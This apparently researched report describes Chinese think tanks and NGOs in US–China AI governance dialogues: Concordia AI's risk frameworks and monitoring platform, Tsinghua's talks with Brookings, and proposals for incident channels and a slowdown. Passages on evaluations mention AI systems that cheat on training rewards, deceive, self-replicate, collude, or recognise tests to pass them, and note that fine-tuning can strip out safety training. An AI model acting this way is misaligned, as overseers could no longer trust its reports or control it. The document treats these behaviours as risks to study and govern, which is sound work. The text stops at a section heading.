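# Chinese think tanks and non-governmental organisations in international AI governance dialogues

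## Who the organisations are and how unofficial dialogue works

Much of the dialogue between China and other countries about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) takes place outside government. Scholars, scientists, retired diplomats and company staff meet to discuss their concerns and sometimes sign joint statements. Many of the Chinese participants work for research organisations that study AI and advise on it but are not government departments. Some of these organisations are private, while others belong to universities or state bodies, so their independence varies. All of them operate within the party-state, a term that covers both the Chinese government and the Chinese Communist Party because Party bodies direct state ones.

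The dialogues mainly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Participants worry that criminals or terrorists could misuse such models, that people could become unable to correct, stop or contain an AI system (loss of control), and that AI systems could build more capable AI systems with less and less human involvement (recursive self-improvement). The proposed remedies range from narrow agreements to a coordinated slowdown. A narrow agreement settles one specific matter and does not limit the speed of AI development. Examples are keeping nuclear weapons under human control and setting up an incident channel, an agreed line through which one state tells another about a dangerous AI event. In a coordinated slowdown, several developers or states would build frontier AI more slowly than they could. Its American proponents in 2026 call it "pacing".

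In 2026, the idea of sharing information about AI incidents was received better in China than the idea of slowing AI development. In May, around the Beijing summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, scholars at Tsinghua and Fudan universities proposed that China and the United States find ways to tell each other about AI incidents. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects their comments. After a second summit in September, the two governments announced such a mechanism. That same month, Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, called on the leading AI companies to slow down. China's Foreign Ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

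Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, spoke at a forum that Tsinghua co-hosted in Hong Kong on 2 December, according to Xie (2026), *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. He argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. In the same session, he said he wanted Beijing and Washington to put the incident mechanism into practice by agreeing on what an AI accident is and which accidents a government must report. Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told the same audience that "development is paramount". Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays the South China Morning Post, reports both men's remarks.

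Knowing who employs these people and which officials listen to them helps explain why they accept one idea and reject the other.

### The organisations, by their tie to the party-state

Concordia AI is the organisation furthest from the state. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a conference biography of Concordia AI's founder, describes it as a Beijing-based social enterprise, a business with a public purpose. Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety. His staff handle relations with the United Nations, the international AI summits and unofficial dialogues, according to *Kwan Yee Ng*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of one of them. The company's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, carries regular briefs, an annual report and updates from a platform that monitors the risks of AI models. Although Concordia AI is private, it published a framework for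 managing frontier risks jointly with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2025.

University centres are a step closer to government. Tsinghua University has two of the relevant ones. Its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) runs a long series of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Its Institute for AI International Governance does policy research, and the Foreign Ministry relies on it for expertise, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an American analysis from summer 2026. The centres' reach comes mostly from their people. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is the institute's honorary dean. She spoke at the CISS–Brookings round in Munich in February 2025, which nearly 40 people attended, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round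 XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). Xue Lan, the institute's founding dean, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance.

Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance publishes analysis of the US-China rivalry, including the American bills on chip-making equipment that Fudan scholars followed around the May summit. Its connection to officials is harder to see from outside.

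Other organisations do technical work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds and tests models and has become one of China's most prolific sources of AI safety research. Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* lists the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) among the subordinate organisations through which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology sets standards and tests and certifies products. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and wrote the piece after the May 2026 summit. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* puts the Shanghai laboratory under "state-backed labs" and CAICT under "government-affiliated think tanks", though the boundaries between laboratories, institutes and think tanks are loose in this group.

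The think tanks run by state organs are the closest to the government. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is one of the country's oldest foreign-policy institutes, and analysts outside China have long reported that it has ties to the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is a state academy under the State Council, China's cabinet. Its scholars speak in public, sometimes before the government announces its position. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai, who directs the international politics programme at one of the academy's institutes, called for the two governments to resume their talks on AI, four months before they agreed to do so. Outsiders cannot tell whether he was ahead of official thinking or already knew of it.

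| Organisation | Type | Sponsor | Main work | Likely access to officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Private social enterprise | None in the state | Reporting on Chinese AI safety, convening, monitoring of model risks | Indirect, through events and joint work with state-backed bodies |
| Tsinghua CISS | University centre | Tsinghua University | Unofficial talks on AI and security | Good in diplomacy, through former officials such as Fu Ying |
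| Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance | University centre | Tsinghua University | Policy research, international forums | Good: the Foreign Ministry relies on it, and its dean chairs an expert committee |
| Fudan Center for Global AI Innovative Governance | University centre | Fudan University | Analysis of US–China AI policy | Uncertain |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | The state | Building and testing models, safety research | Good on technical questions |
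| CAICT | Technical institute | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Standards, testing, certification | Direct, inside its own ministry |
| CICIR | State think tank | Reportedly the Ministry of State Security | Foreign-policy analysis | Probably direct, and out of public view |
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | State academy | State Council | Research across the social sciences | Probably direct, through official reporting lines |

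None of these bodies publishes a log of its meetings with officials, so outsiders have to infer its access from its sponsor and the posts its senior staff hold. That inference could overstate or understate access. For example, a well-connected professor may reach a minister more easily than a junior analyst at a state academy.

### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) defines Track 1 as talks between governments, Track 1.5 as talks that mix officials with outside experts, and Track 2 as talks with only unofficial participants. The essay's second author, Sun Chenghao, works at Tsinghua's CISS. At a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026, people from Chinese agencies, local authorities and think tanks discussed AI and trade with an American group that included the Asia Society, according to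 MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

The term "unofficial" is imprecise, because participants in these dialogues may have ties to their governments. In May 2024, while American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva, a Track 2 group met in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described the participants as influential experts "with close government ties". The term is even less precise on the Chinese side, where a CAICT engineer at a Track 2 meeting holds no government office but works for an institute run by a ministry.

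A hypothetical proposal shows how the tracks connect. Suppose a professor from Beijing and a retired American official meet at a Track 2 session in Singapore and outline a rule for AI agents that escape their developers' control. If an agent developed in one country reached computers in the other, the first country's government would phone a named office in the other's capital within 24 hours.

A rule about AI that "slips out of control" could fail during the session itself, because defining that phrase takes engineers. Xu and Sun found that most participants in recent Track 2 talks on AI were foreign-policy and military specialists, with few technical or industry people among them. The engineers who do attend have reasons to say little. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, warns that participants may spread knowledge of how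 to build dangerous systems or accidentally reveal what their own side's systems can do. Participants also need time to discuss vocabulary, and CISS and Brookings devoted the opening session of their Munich round to terminology.

If the group agrees, it can publish a joint text. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of an established dialogue in which former officials and experts held off-the-record discussions over four days in Beijing in October 2025. This arrangement lets people speak freely and still gives officials a written text, without committing either government to anything.

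Back in Beijing, the professor may write a short internal report on the Singapore rule and send it to the Foreign Ministry, which may not reply. Or she may leave the rule out because she thinks the subject is unwelcome, a decision strongly influenced by China's laws and political controls. If an official is interested, they can use a Track 1.5 meeting to test the rule and hear American objections without committing the ministry. The Americans might ask who in Beijing would answer a call in the middle of the night, and whether that person would have the authority to give orders.

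The hardest stage is inside the Chinese government. The Foreign Ministry does not collect reports of AI incidents. The internet regulator, the industry ministry and the police would each hold part of the information, and according to the Asia Society's analysis, the Foreign Ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct them. One of these agencies might object that a call to Washington would reveal weaknesses in Chinese networks to a foreign power. Without a decision from higher up, the rule would not be put into practice.

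If every office agrees, the rule reaches Track 1, where the governments negotiate. It can still fail during the negotiations or after the announcement. The Geneva talks of 2024 preceded an understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi, later that year, that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. The Asia Society blames this on generalist diplomats running the channel without the agencies that understand the models, and concludes that endorsement by leaders alone "produces a channel rather than a process". The real incident mechanism of September 2026 may be in a similar position. According to reports from the Hong Kong forum in December, its status was unclear.

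Ideas can also pass from officials to scholars. An official who wants to know how Washington would react to a suggestion can ask a scholar to raise it as her own, so that nobody loses face if the Americans dislike it. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes this early, exploratory use as a strength of its own dialogue with Tsinghua, which could take up new issues before governments had fully worked out their positions. Brookings is judging its own project, but the dates are consistent with its claim. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), the two institutions began their talks in October 2019, more than four years before the governments met in Geneva.

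### How advice reaches officials

A professor's internal report is one of several ways academics' ideas reach the Chinese government, and the expert committee is the easiest to observe. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) contrasts the academics who tend to fill the government's advisory bodies with the technology executives who often dominate the debate in the United States. In September 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology's AI governance committee, which Xue Lan chairs, issued ethical norms that included keeping AI always "under human control". Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, presented two years later, used nearly the same words.

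Sheehan treats the later text as an echo of the earlier one. That is plausible, though a matching phrase does not prove that the committee supplied it. Party leaders had asked for "controllable" AI for years, and in context they seem to have meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology more than the behaviour of the systems. The committee's wording has the narrower, technical sense, which is some reason to think that the scientists' version had reached the top leadership by 2023.

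Very few advisers speak to the leadership in person. The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group of about two dozen people, holds "collective study sessions" at which an outside specialist lectures. As of August 2024, Gao Wen was the only scientist who had led one on AI. His opposition in Hong Kong to a slowdown therefore carries more weight than a professor's opinion normally would.

Chinese scholars and think tanks write internal reports (*neican*, "internal reference") for readers inside the party-state, and the public does not see them. A senior leader who finds a report useful may write a comment on it, and the offices concerned then have to respond. Universities and think tanks value these comments as evidence of influence. Because the reports are secret, a scholar's published essays are an incomplete guide to what she tells officials, and outsiders cannot know how often a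 report about frontier AI has changed a decision.

Ministries also commission research, which gives professors a reader in government but lets the ministry choose the question. Institutes owned by a ministry, such as CAICT, do this work routinely, and bodies under the industry ministry do much of the technical preparation for China's AI rules. The Foreign Ministry's dependence on Tsinghua and other outside experts has a similar effect, because without its own specialists it has to rely on others' accounts of what AI models can do.

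Experts may have their most concrete influence through the drafting of standards, which is slow and technical. The most important committee is TC260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the internet regulator. Its working groups include people from institutes, universities and companies. TC260 and CNCERT, the national cyber-emergency centre, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The second version, published a year later, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sheehan reports that this version now serves as the plan for batches of new technical standards, many of them from a new TC260 working group on AI safety. A further update on 14 September 2026 included a warning about a tendency towards recursive self-improvement. A concern raised at scientists' meetings can therefore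 end up in a document that companies have to read, although the framework is only guidance and a binding rule needs a regulator's backing.

Experts occasionally press for a new institution. In 2024 Chinese specialists urged the government to found an AI safety institute, a body that tests advanced models and represents its country in technical exchanges. Foreign contacts had told the Chinese side that it would need one to be considered for a new international network. After months of debate, in which different parts of the bureaucracy competed to control the institute, the government settled on an association of existing organisations instead. Sheehan, whose account draws partly on private conversations, doubts that the association has any power beyond that of its members.

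### The ministries on the receiving end

Five ministries or commissions deal with most of this advice, and all five sent people to Geneva in 2024.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator. It led the drafting of China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. It also runs the system under which companies register and test models before release, so an expert who wants mandatory testing of frontier models has to convince the CAC. For years those tests mainly covered politically sensitive content, but over roughly the past two years the CAC and the bodies under it have begun to cover cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents. The CAC also serves as the office of a Party commission whose chairman, Cai Qi, is Xi's chief of staff.

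The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Chinese leaders became alarmed by the gap with the United States and apparently gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries. They did not announce this, and it is unclear how the coordination works. The NDRC also leads "AI+", the national plan to spread AI through the economy.

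The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) handles long-range scientific questions. It probably wrote the 2017 national AI plan, and since 2023 it has housed the office of the Party's science and technology commission. People at MOST now compare it to the White House science office. It now has a smaller role in regulating AI, but it advises the leadership on where the science is going, so a warning about recursive self-improvement would naturally go there. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them.

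The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad. Its arms control department coordinates AI affairs, and the department's head has the title of coordinator. But in Geneva, the department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation.

The two proposals of 2026 depend on different parts of the government. An incident channel needs the Foreign Ministry to negotiate it and the CAC or a body under it to supply the information, and neither would have to give up a goal. A coordinated slowdown would need the consent of the NDRC and MIIT, whose task is to get more AI into the economy sooner. This is an inference from the ministries' duties, and an order from Xi could override any objections. It suggests that few offices would have a reason to pass on an adviser's paper proposing a slowdown.

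Sheehan writes that the people best placed to engage with Americans often hold no real power in the Chinese system, while powerful people often lack the experience or inclination to engage with outsiders. His clearest example is the CAC, which has the authority to make companies test their models and a short line of communication to Xi's inner circle. But it focuses on domestic matters and, as far as Sheehan knows, has little experience of discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. The Foreign Ministry has the opposite problem. Sheehan warns that parts of his account are informed speculation, since outsiders can see little of the ministries' internal politics, and that he has never been a diplomat.

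The Asia Society independently reaches a similar conclusion and finds the same gap in Washington. The US government's model-testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has most of the government's expertise on frontier models, but its agreements with companies are voluntary and it cannot block a release. The Asia Society writes that none of the Chinese scientists and organisations most active in unofficial talks, including Concordia AI, has formal authority to negotiate. It still advises American officials to seek them out, because a government channel will need working-level knowledge and trust, and they are the most likely to supply both.

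## Concordia AI: reporting, convening and testing models from Beijing

Brian Tse founded and heads Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute where he is an affiliate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the organisation as independent and says it aims to reduce catastrophic risks from frontier AI and coordinate global preparations for them. It is usually called a "social enterprise", a term that does not specify its legal form, while the George H. W. Bush Foundation for U.S.-China Relations calls it a startup.

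It is unclear who funds Concordia AI. The Centre, the Bush foundation and SCAI publish biographies of Tse that list his posts in detail, but none names a funder or gives a founding year for the organisation. The claim that it is independent therefore rests on its own account. A foreign foundation, a Chinese city government and an AI developer would each exert a different kind of pressure as funders, and foreign money would also be subject to Chinese legal restrictions.

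Tse advises the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event, on governance. He also sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance and serves as an AI expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology, the official umbrella body for the country's scientific societies. Outside China, he belonged to the consultative network of the United Nations' advisory body on AI and was a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits. The Chinese posts are advisory, but they bring Concordia AI, a private company, closer to the party-state than its ownership suggests. Tse also risks losing them if he publicly disagrees with official policy.

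### Reporting on China for readers abroad

Much of Concordia AI's work is reporting on Chinese AI safety for a foreign audience. It has published the report *State of AI Safety in China* since 2023 and released the 2026 edition on 14 July with an interactive website.

For the spring 2024 edition, Concordia AI collected Chinese preprints and papers relevant to frontier safety and looked at which lines of research were growing. Work on alignment, the attempt to make models do what people intend, had moved beyond refining a standard training method that uses human ratings. Researchers had begun to ask how to align interacting AI agents. Testers were paying more attention to power-seeking and chemical or biological misuse, whereas earlier tests had concentrated on toxic language, bias and content security. There seemed to be less Chinese work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside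 a model.

A foreign laboratory can use a survey like this to find Chinese counterparts. The survey is weaker evidence about industry, because universities can publish many papers on dangerous capabilities while companies release models without testing for those capabilities.

The newsletter comes out more often. In early 2025 Concordia AI fell behind on it because staff were busy with the Paris AI summit, and one issue had to cover three months. By autumn 2026 Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad were producing a brief every two or three weeks. The subjects included a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from cheating on their training rewards, and AI laws that Chinese experts had drafted.

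Kwan Yee Ng, who handles much of the company's international work, has given the same kind of explanation in person. Her talk *AI Policy in China*, published by the American research organisation FAR.AI, described China's habit of trying policies locally before adopting them nationally. Six provincial-level governments, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, had by then issued policies on large models or artificial general intelligence. These mainly promoted development but also included provisions on safety testing and international cooperation.

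Concordia AI publishes its own opinions alongside those it reports. Its *AI Safety in China #24* summarises proposals from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese body with close ties to the CAC, the internet regulator. The conference's report called for consensus on "uncontrollable risks", early warning across borders, and emergency protocols under which countries could suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of models. Under the heading "Implications", Concordia AI said it thought the report put much more emphasis on frontier safety than the conference's earlier publications and could influence the regulator. This was a judgement about the report's importance and did not make the emergency halt Concordia AI's own policy.

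The May 2026 brief on the new government dialogue also combines expert views with Concordia AI's own. Its title attributes cautious optimism to Chinese experts. Concordia AI commented that the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety and could lead to more substantial breakthroughs.

In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, an opinion piece written in his own name for Time magazine, Tse criticises an argument he finds common in American policy and technology circles. According to this argument, China does not care about AI safety, so American regulation would only help China pull ahead, and the United States would be safer racing, even recklessly. Tse rejects the premise and says the argument gives cover for a race to the bottom.

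His argument depends on how seriously China takes safety in practice, on which the evidence is mixed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) credits Shanghai AI Laboratory with a risk strategy and evaluations that build on the best practice abroad. It also reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy worldwide. Concordia AI's reporting naturally includes many papers and official statements, which are easier to produce than changes in how a company releases its products. The company also has some interest in presenting a favourable picture, because foreigners would have less need for its guidance if China were doing little on AI safety.

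### Summits and forums

The international AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. Ng helped write the scientific report on advanced AI that grew out of the Bletchley meeting, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Thirty countries, the United Nations and the European Union supported that report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) again lists her among its contributors. This work lets someone who follows Chinese research closely comment on a text that diplomats from many countries use, though it gives Concordia AI no say in negotiations.

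On 5 July 2024, Concordia AI held a forum on frontier AI safety and governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Speakers included Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Premier Li Qiang had opened the conference the day before. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* records that the company held another forum at the July 2025 conference, which Li also opened.

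In 2026 Xi Jinping attended the conference for the first time. Concordia AI added AI agents to the name of that year's forum, where speakers discussed open models, recursive self-improvement and global governance. The speakers included Bengio; Xue Lan of Tsinghua; Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory; Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy; and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. The public forum in Shanghai took place two months before American executives cited recursive self-improvement as a reason to slow down.

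The effects of such a forum are difficult to measure, since appearing on a panel commits nobody to anything. The results of some related workshops are easier to identify. Concordia AI and FAR.AI held one on the governance of open models at the 2026 conference in Shanghai, after Concordia AI had co-hosted another in Paris. In guidance published that November, Tse and colleagues thank the participants in both workshops for their contributions.

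### The framework written with Shanghai AI Laboratory

Concordia AI's most detailed advice is its guidance for developers. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, first published with Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2025 and now in its second edition, sets out how a company should decide whether a model is safe to release. Under the framework, a developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model against them, evaluates the result, takes measures to reduce the risk, and makes someone responsible for the whole process.

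A red line is a threshold marking an outcome that the authors consider unacceptable. A yellow line is a lower threshold that serves as an early warning, at which a developer should tighten its safety measures. The second edition sets specific red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

The early-warning idea comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which Shanghai AI Laboratory researchers wrote as an extension of company policies such as Anthropic's. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need stricter assurance. The "law" is a principle that safety should improve in step with capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. Read strictly, it would require a developer to hold back whenever safety fell behind, but a company could also treat it as a reason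 to spend more on safety and keep developing its models.

To judge how close a model is to a line, assessors examine the deployment environment (where and under what controls the model will run), the threat source (such as a criminal, a careless user or a fault in the model itself) and the enabling capability (the ability that would make the harm possible). They give special attention to abilities that remove a bottleneck. For example, a model may help a poisoner a great deal if it solves the step where amateurs usually fail, but it adds little if it only explains well-known chemistry that is available in a library.

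The result places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. In the green zone, the developer can deploy the model and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. In the red zone, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. Developers should keep reducing the risk until it reaches an acceptable level, so a red result is meant to lead to further work on the model.

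A developer might find that its new model can discover unknown flaws in hospital software and write programs that exploit them. If the model has crossed only the yellow line, the developer could offer it through an online service to customers whose identities have been checked, block requests for attacks, and monitor their use. If the model has crossed the red line, those precautions are not enough and the developer should withhold it.

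*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied the framework's first edition to recent frontier models in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled autonomous AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. All the models fell in the green or yellow zones, and none crossed a red line.

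That result is reassuring only if the red lines were well chosen, and the laboratory belongs to the industry it was judging. Frontier models have also become far more capable since the result was published in July 2025. The list of areas is still relevant, because uncontrolled AI research is close to what people now call recursive self-improvement. A state-backed Chinese laboratory was therefore testing for it more than a year before Amodei's appeal.

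### What changes when anyone can download the model

The first framework assumed that developers keep control of their models. Many Chinese developers give up that control by publishing the weights, the numerical parameters that make a model work. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it on their own computers. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published a companion framework for these open-weight models. Z.AI makes the GLM models and grew out of technology developed at Tsinghua.

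Tse and colleagues accept that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, hospitals or banks can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and defenders can adapt a model to look for weaknesses in their networks. Developers in poorer countries can build on systems they could not afford to train. Tse and colleagues are concerned about the small number of open models at or near the frontier, where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

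Open release, however, removes most of the tools for the yellow zone. A developer cannot check the identity of people who download redistributed copies, filter their requests, or withdraw the model later. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, remains in the released weights, but further training on a few harmful examples can undo it. Even well-meaning users can weaken it by training the model on ordinary data.

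For this reason the paper recommends stricter thresholds for open models. It distinguishes ordinary users, who can only use tools others have made, from skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of an AI company. Once one capable team removes the safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can download it. A developer therefore has to assess what a well-resourced attacker could do with the weights, and its testers should try to make the model dangerous themselves before release.

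A developer should also compare the model with what is already available. If an open model only repeats what people can get cheaply elsewhere, it adds little risk. The paper recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring only for open releases that are more capable than the best closed models. Models well below the frontier need only light checks. But small increases in risk can accumulate, so developers should review each release and occasionally the trend across releases.

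The framework for open models also includes society's ability to absorb harm. Good network defences and mandatory checks on orders of synthetic DNA raise this ability. A model crosses the threshold when the danger from its capability, setting and possible users exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable two years later, once defences have improved.

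| Zone | Developer keeps control of the model | Developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment and continued monitoring | Full release, with documentation and feedback channels |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged release, access for approved users, or an online service while the developer assesses the weights |
| Red | Suspend deployment, development or both | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

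Staged release is the most practical part of this advice. The framework's example is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners tested first. Wider access followed, and the weights became public only after the safety evaluations were complete. The published framework did not prompt that decision, since Concordia AI's newsletter was already covering the staged release on 10 September, two months before the framework came out. The two organisations may have discussed the idea earlier, or Concordia AI may have written down what Z.AI was already doing.

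Tse and colleagues consider removing dangerous material from the training data one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. They acknowledge that a user can still give the model that material later, for example by connecting it to a database. They also note that "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training, has tended to hide it instead. They cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

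The framework relies heavily on judgement. It combines the considerations into an overall assessment without a separate test for each, and is written in the expectation that people will reach different conclusions about the same model. That may be realistic, but it makes it easy for a company under commercial pressure to place its model in the yellow zone. Neither Concordia AI nor Z.AI can require other developers to use the framework.

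Another weakness is that the paper leaves loss of control off its list of risks that open release might make worse. It says there is no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk compared with closed release, and that the list will be revised if evidence appears. The general framework still covers loss of control for all models. But the paper's central point about open weights is that nobody can recall them, and being unable to withdraw a model seems especially serious if people can no longer control it.

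### Concordia AI's monitoring of frontier models

Concordia AI also scores models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in four risk domains. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the platform's risk index rose in all four, by 17% to 50% depending on the domain.

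The underlying tests are easier to interpret. On one measure of safeguards, where a higher score is safer, 40% of models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60. Only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families stayed above 80 across all the tests. On MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise indicates is true, only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model could mislead people about its abilities or actions.

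Concordia AI wrote in its report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, that misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. One possible reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse to give a recipe for a nerve agent, and customers and regulators notice when it fails to. Honest behaviour in unforeseen situations is harder to specify. If the difference persists, models could look safer to the public every year while the risk of losing control of them, which most worries many of the scientists in international dialogues, stays the same.

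Concordia AI launched the second version of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference. The headline of its 12 August update said that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold", but it gave neither the size of the increase nor the name of the threshold. Under the framework's rules, the threshold could be a yellow line, which calls for tighter controls, or a red line, which calls for suspension. The update also came less than a month after the new version's launch. If that version changed the tests or the scale, scores could have jumped without any change in the models. A comparison between versions is only sound if the same models have taken both sets of tests.

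The index has broader limitations. The meaning of a score depends on how the designers weigh a model's abilities against its safeguards, and a 50% increase does not mean that the chance of a disaster has risen by 50%. Honesty is a proxy for controllability, but a model could be honest in tests and still behave badly when given more autonomy. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that ordinary testing shows only the minimum an attacker could extract from a model. Good safeguard scores are least informative for open-weight models, because anyone with the skill can remove their safeguards.

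Concordia AI's position as a monitor is also slightly awkward, because it presents the platform as an independent evaluation but writes guidance with developers and needs their cooperation for its forums and workshops. The results above show no sign that it favours Chinese companies, since the two model families with the most consistent safeguards were American. Outsiders could check this if Concordia AI published the full method and the individual scores.

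No company appears to have changed a model or delayed a release because of the platform. Chinese developers took some safety measures in autumn 2026, including the new department at ByteDance and steps to limit the use of Kimi models for cyber offence, but nothing connects these to Concordia AI's scores. A public ranking may influence engineers without anyone acknowledging it. The cooperation with Z.AI is better evidence that a developer is willing to listen, though it is unclear which side influenced the other.

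### Its recommendations and the question of a slowdown

Concordia AI bases its recommendations to governments on this work. It wants developers and states to agree on red lines and manage risks throughout a model's life. Tse and colleagues endorse the UN scientific panel's call for shared, standardised risk thresholds. They also suggest that developers and others share early warnings and respond to incidents together, partly because the original developer of an open model cannot see what happens to it after release. This resembles an incident channel between governments, although the suggestion is aimed mainly at the AI industry.

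The company's position on a coordinated slowdown is much less clear. On 23 September 2026, eleven days after Amodei's appeal, Concordia AI published a brief about the new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The subtitle listed "Pacing the Frontier" and the China–US talks as other subjects. The next brief, on 15 October, led with the future of those talks after the summit, and the one on 29 October led with China's new controls on AI exports. Concordia AI neither supports nor opposes a slowdown in any of the three titles or subtitles. They show that it told its readers about the proposal, but they are no basis for attributing a position to Tse.

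Tse's arguments elsewhere are compatible with more than one view. In the Time article he objects to reckless racing, but someone can oppose a race and still want each country to develop AI as fast as it safely can. The framework could require a developer to suspend work on a model, which goes further than many narrow agreements. But the suspension would apply only to that model, after a particular finding, and other developers could continue. In a coordinated slowdown, companies would hold back even if none of their models had triggered such a finding.

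Supporters of a slowdown could reply that a test result may come too late. If models can recognise tests, a dangerous one might pass, and if AI systems are speeding up AI research, there may be little time between the yellow line and the red one. The case for thresholds is that they require restraint only when there is evidence of danger, and that they apply equally to American and Chinese developers. A Chinese developer can therefore accept a red line without accepting that it should stay behind its American competitors. This matters a lot in Beijing, where state media called the American proposal "self-serving", as The Straits Times reported.

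## Tsinghua University and Brookings: unofficial US–China talks on AI and security

While Concordia AI writes mostly for people who build and test models, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is more concerned with what governments and armed forces do with AI. The university founded the think tank in November 2018. CISS says it does commissioned research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. This work helps ideas from its foreign dialogues reach officials, but American participants have to assume that their remarks may end up in a report to a ministry.

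CISS also talks to Europeans. Its *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers four meetings that CISS held in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Switzerland. CISS's dialogue with the Brookings Institution is older, and the participants have said much more about it in public.

### Who takes part, and on what terms

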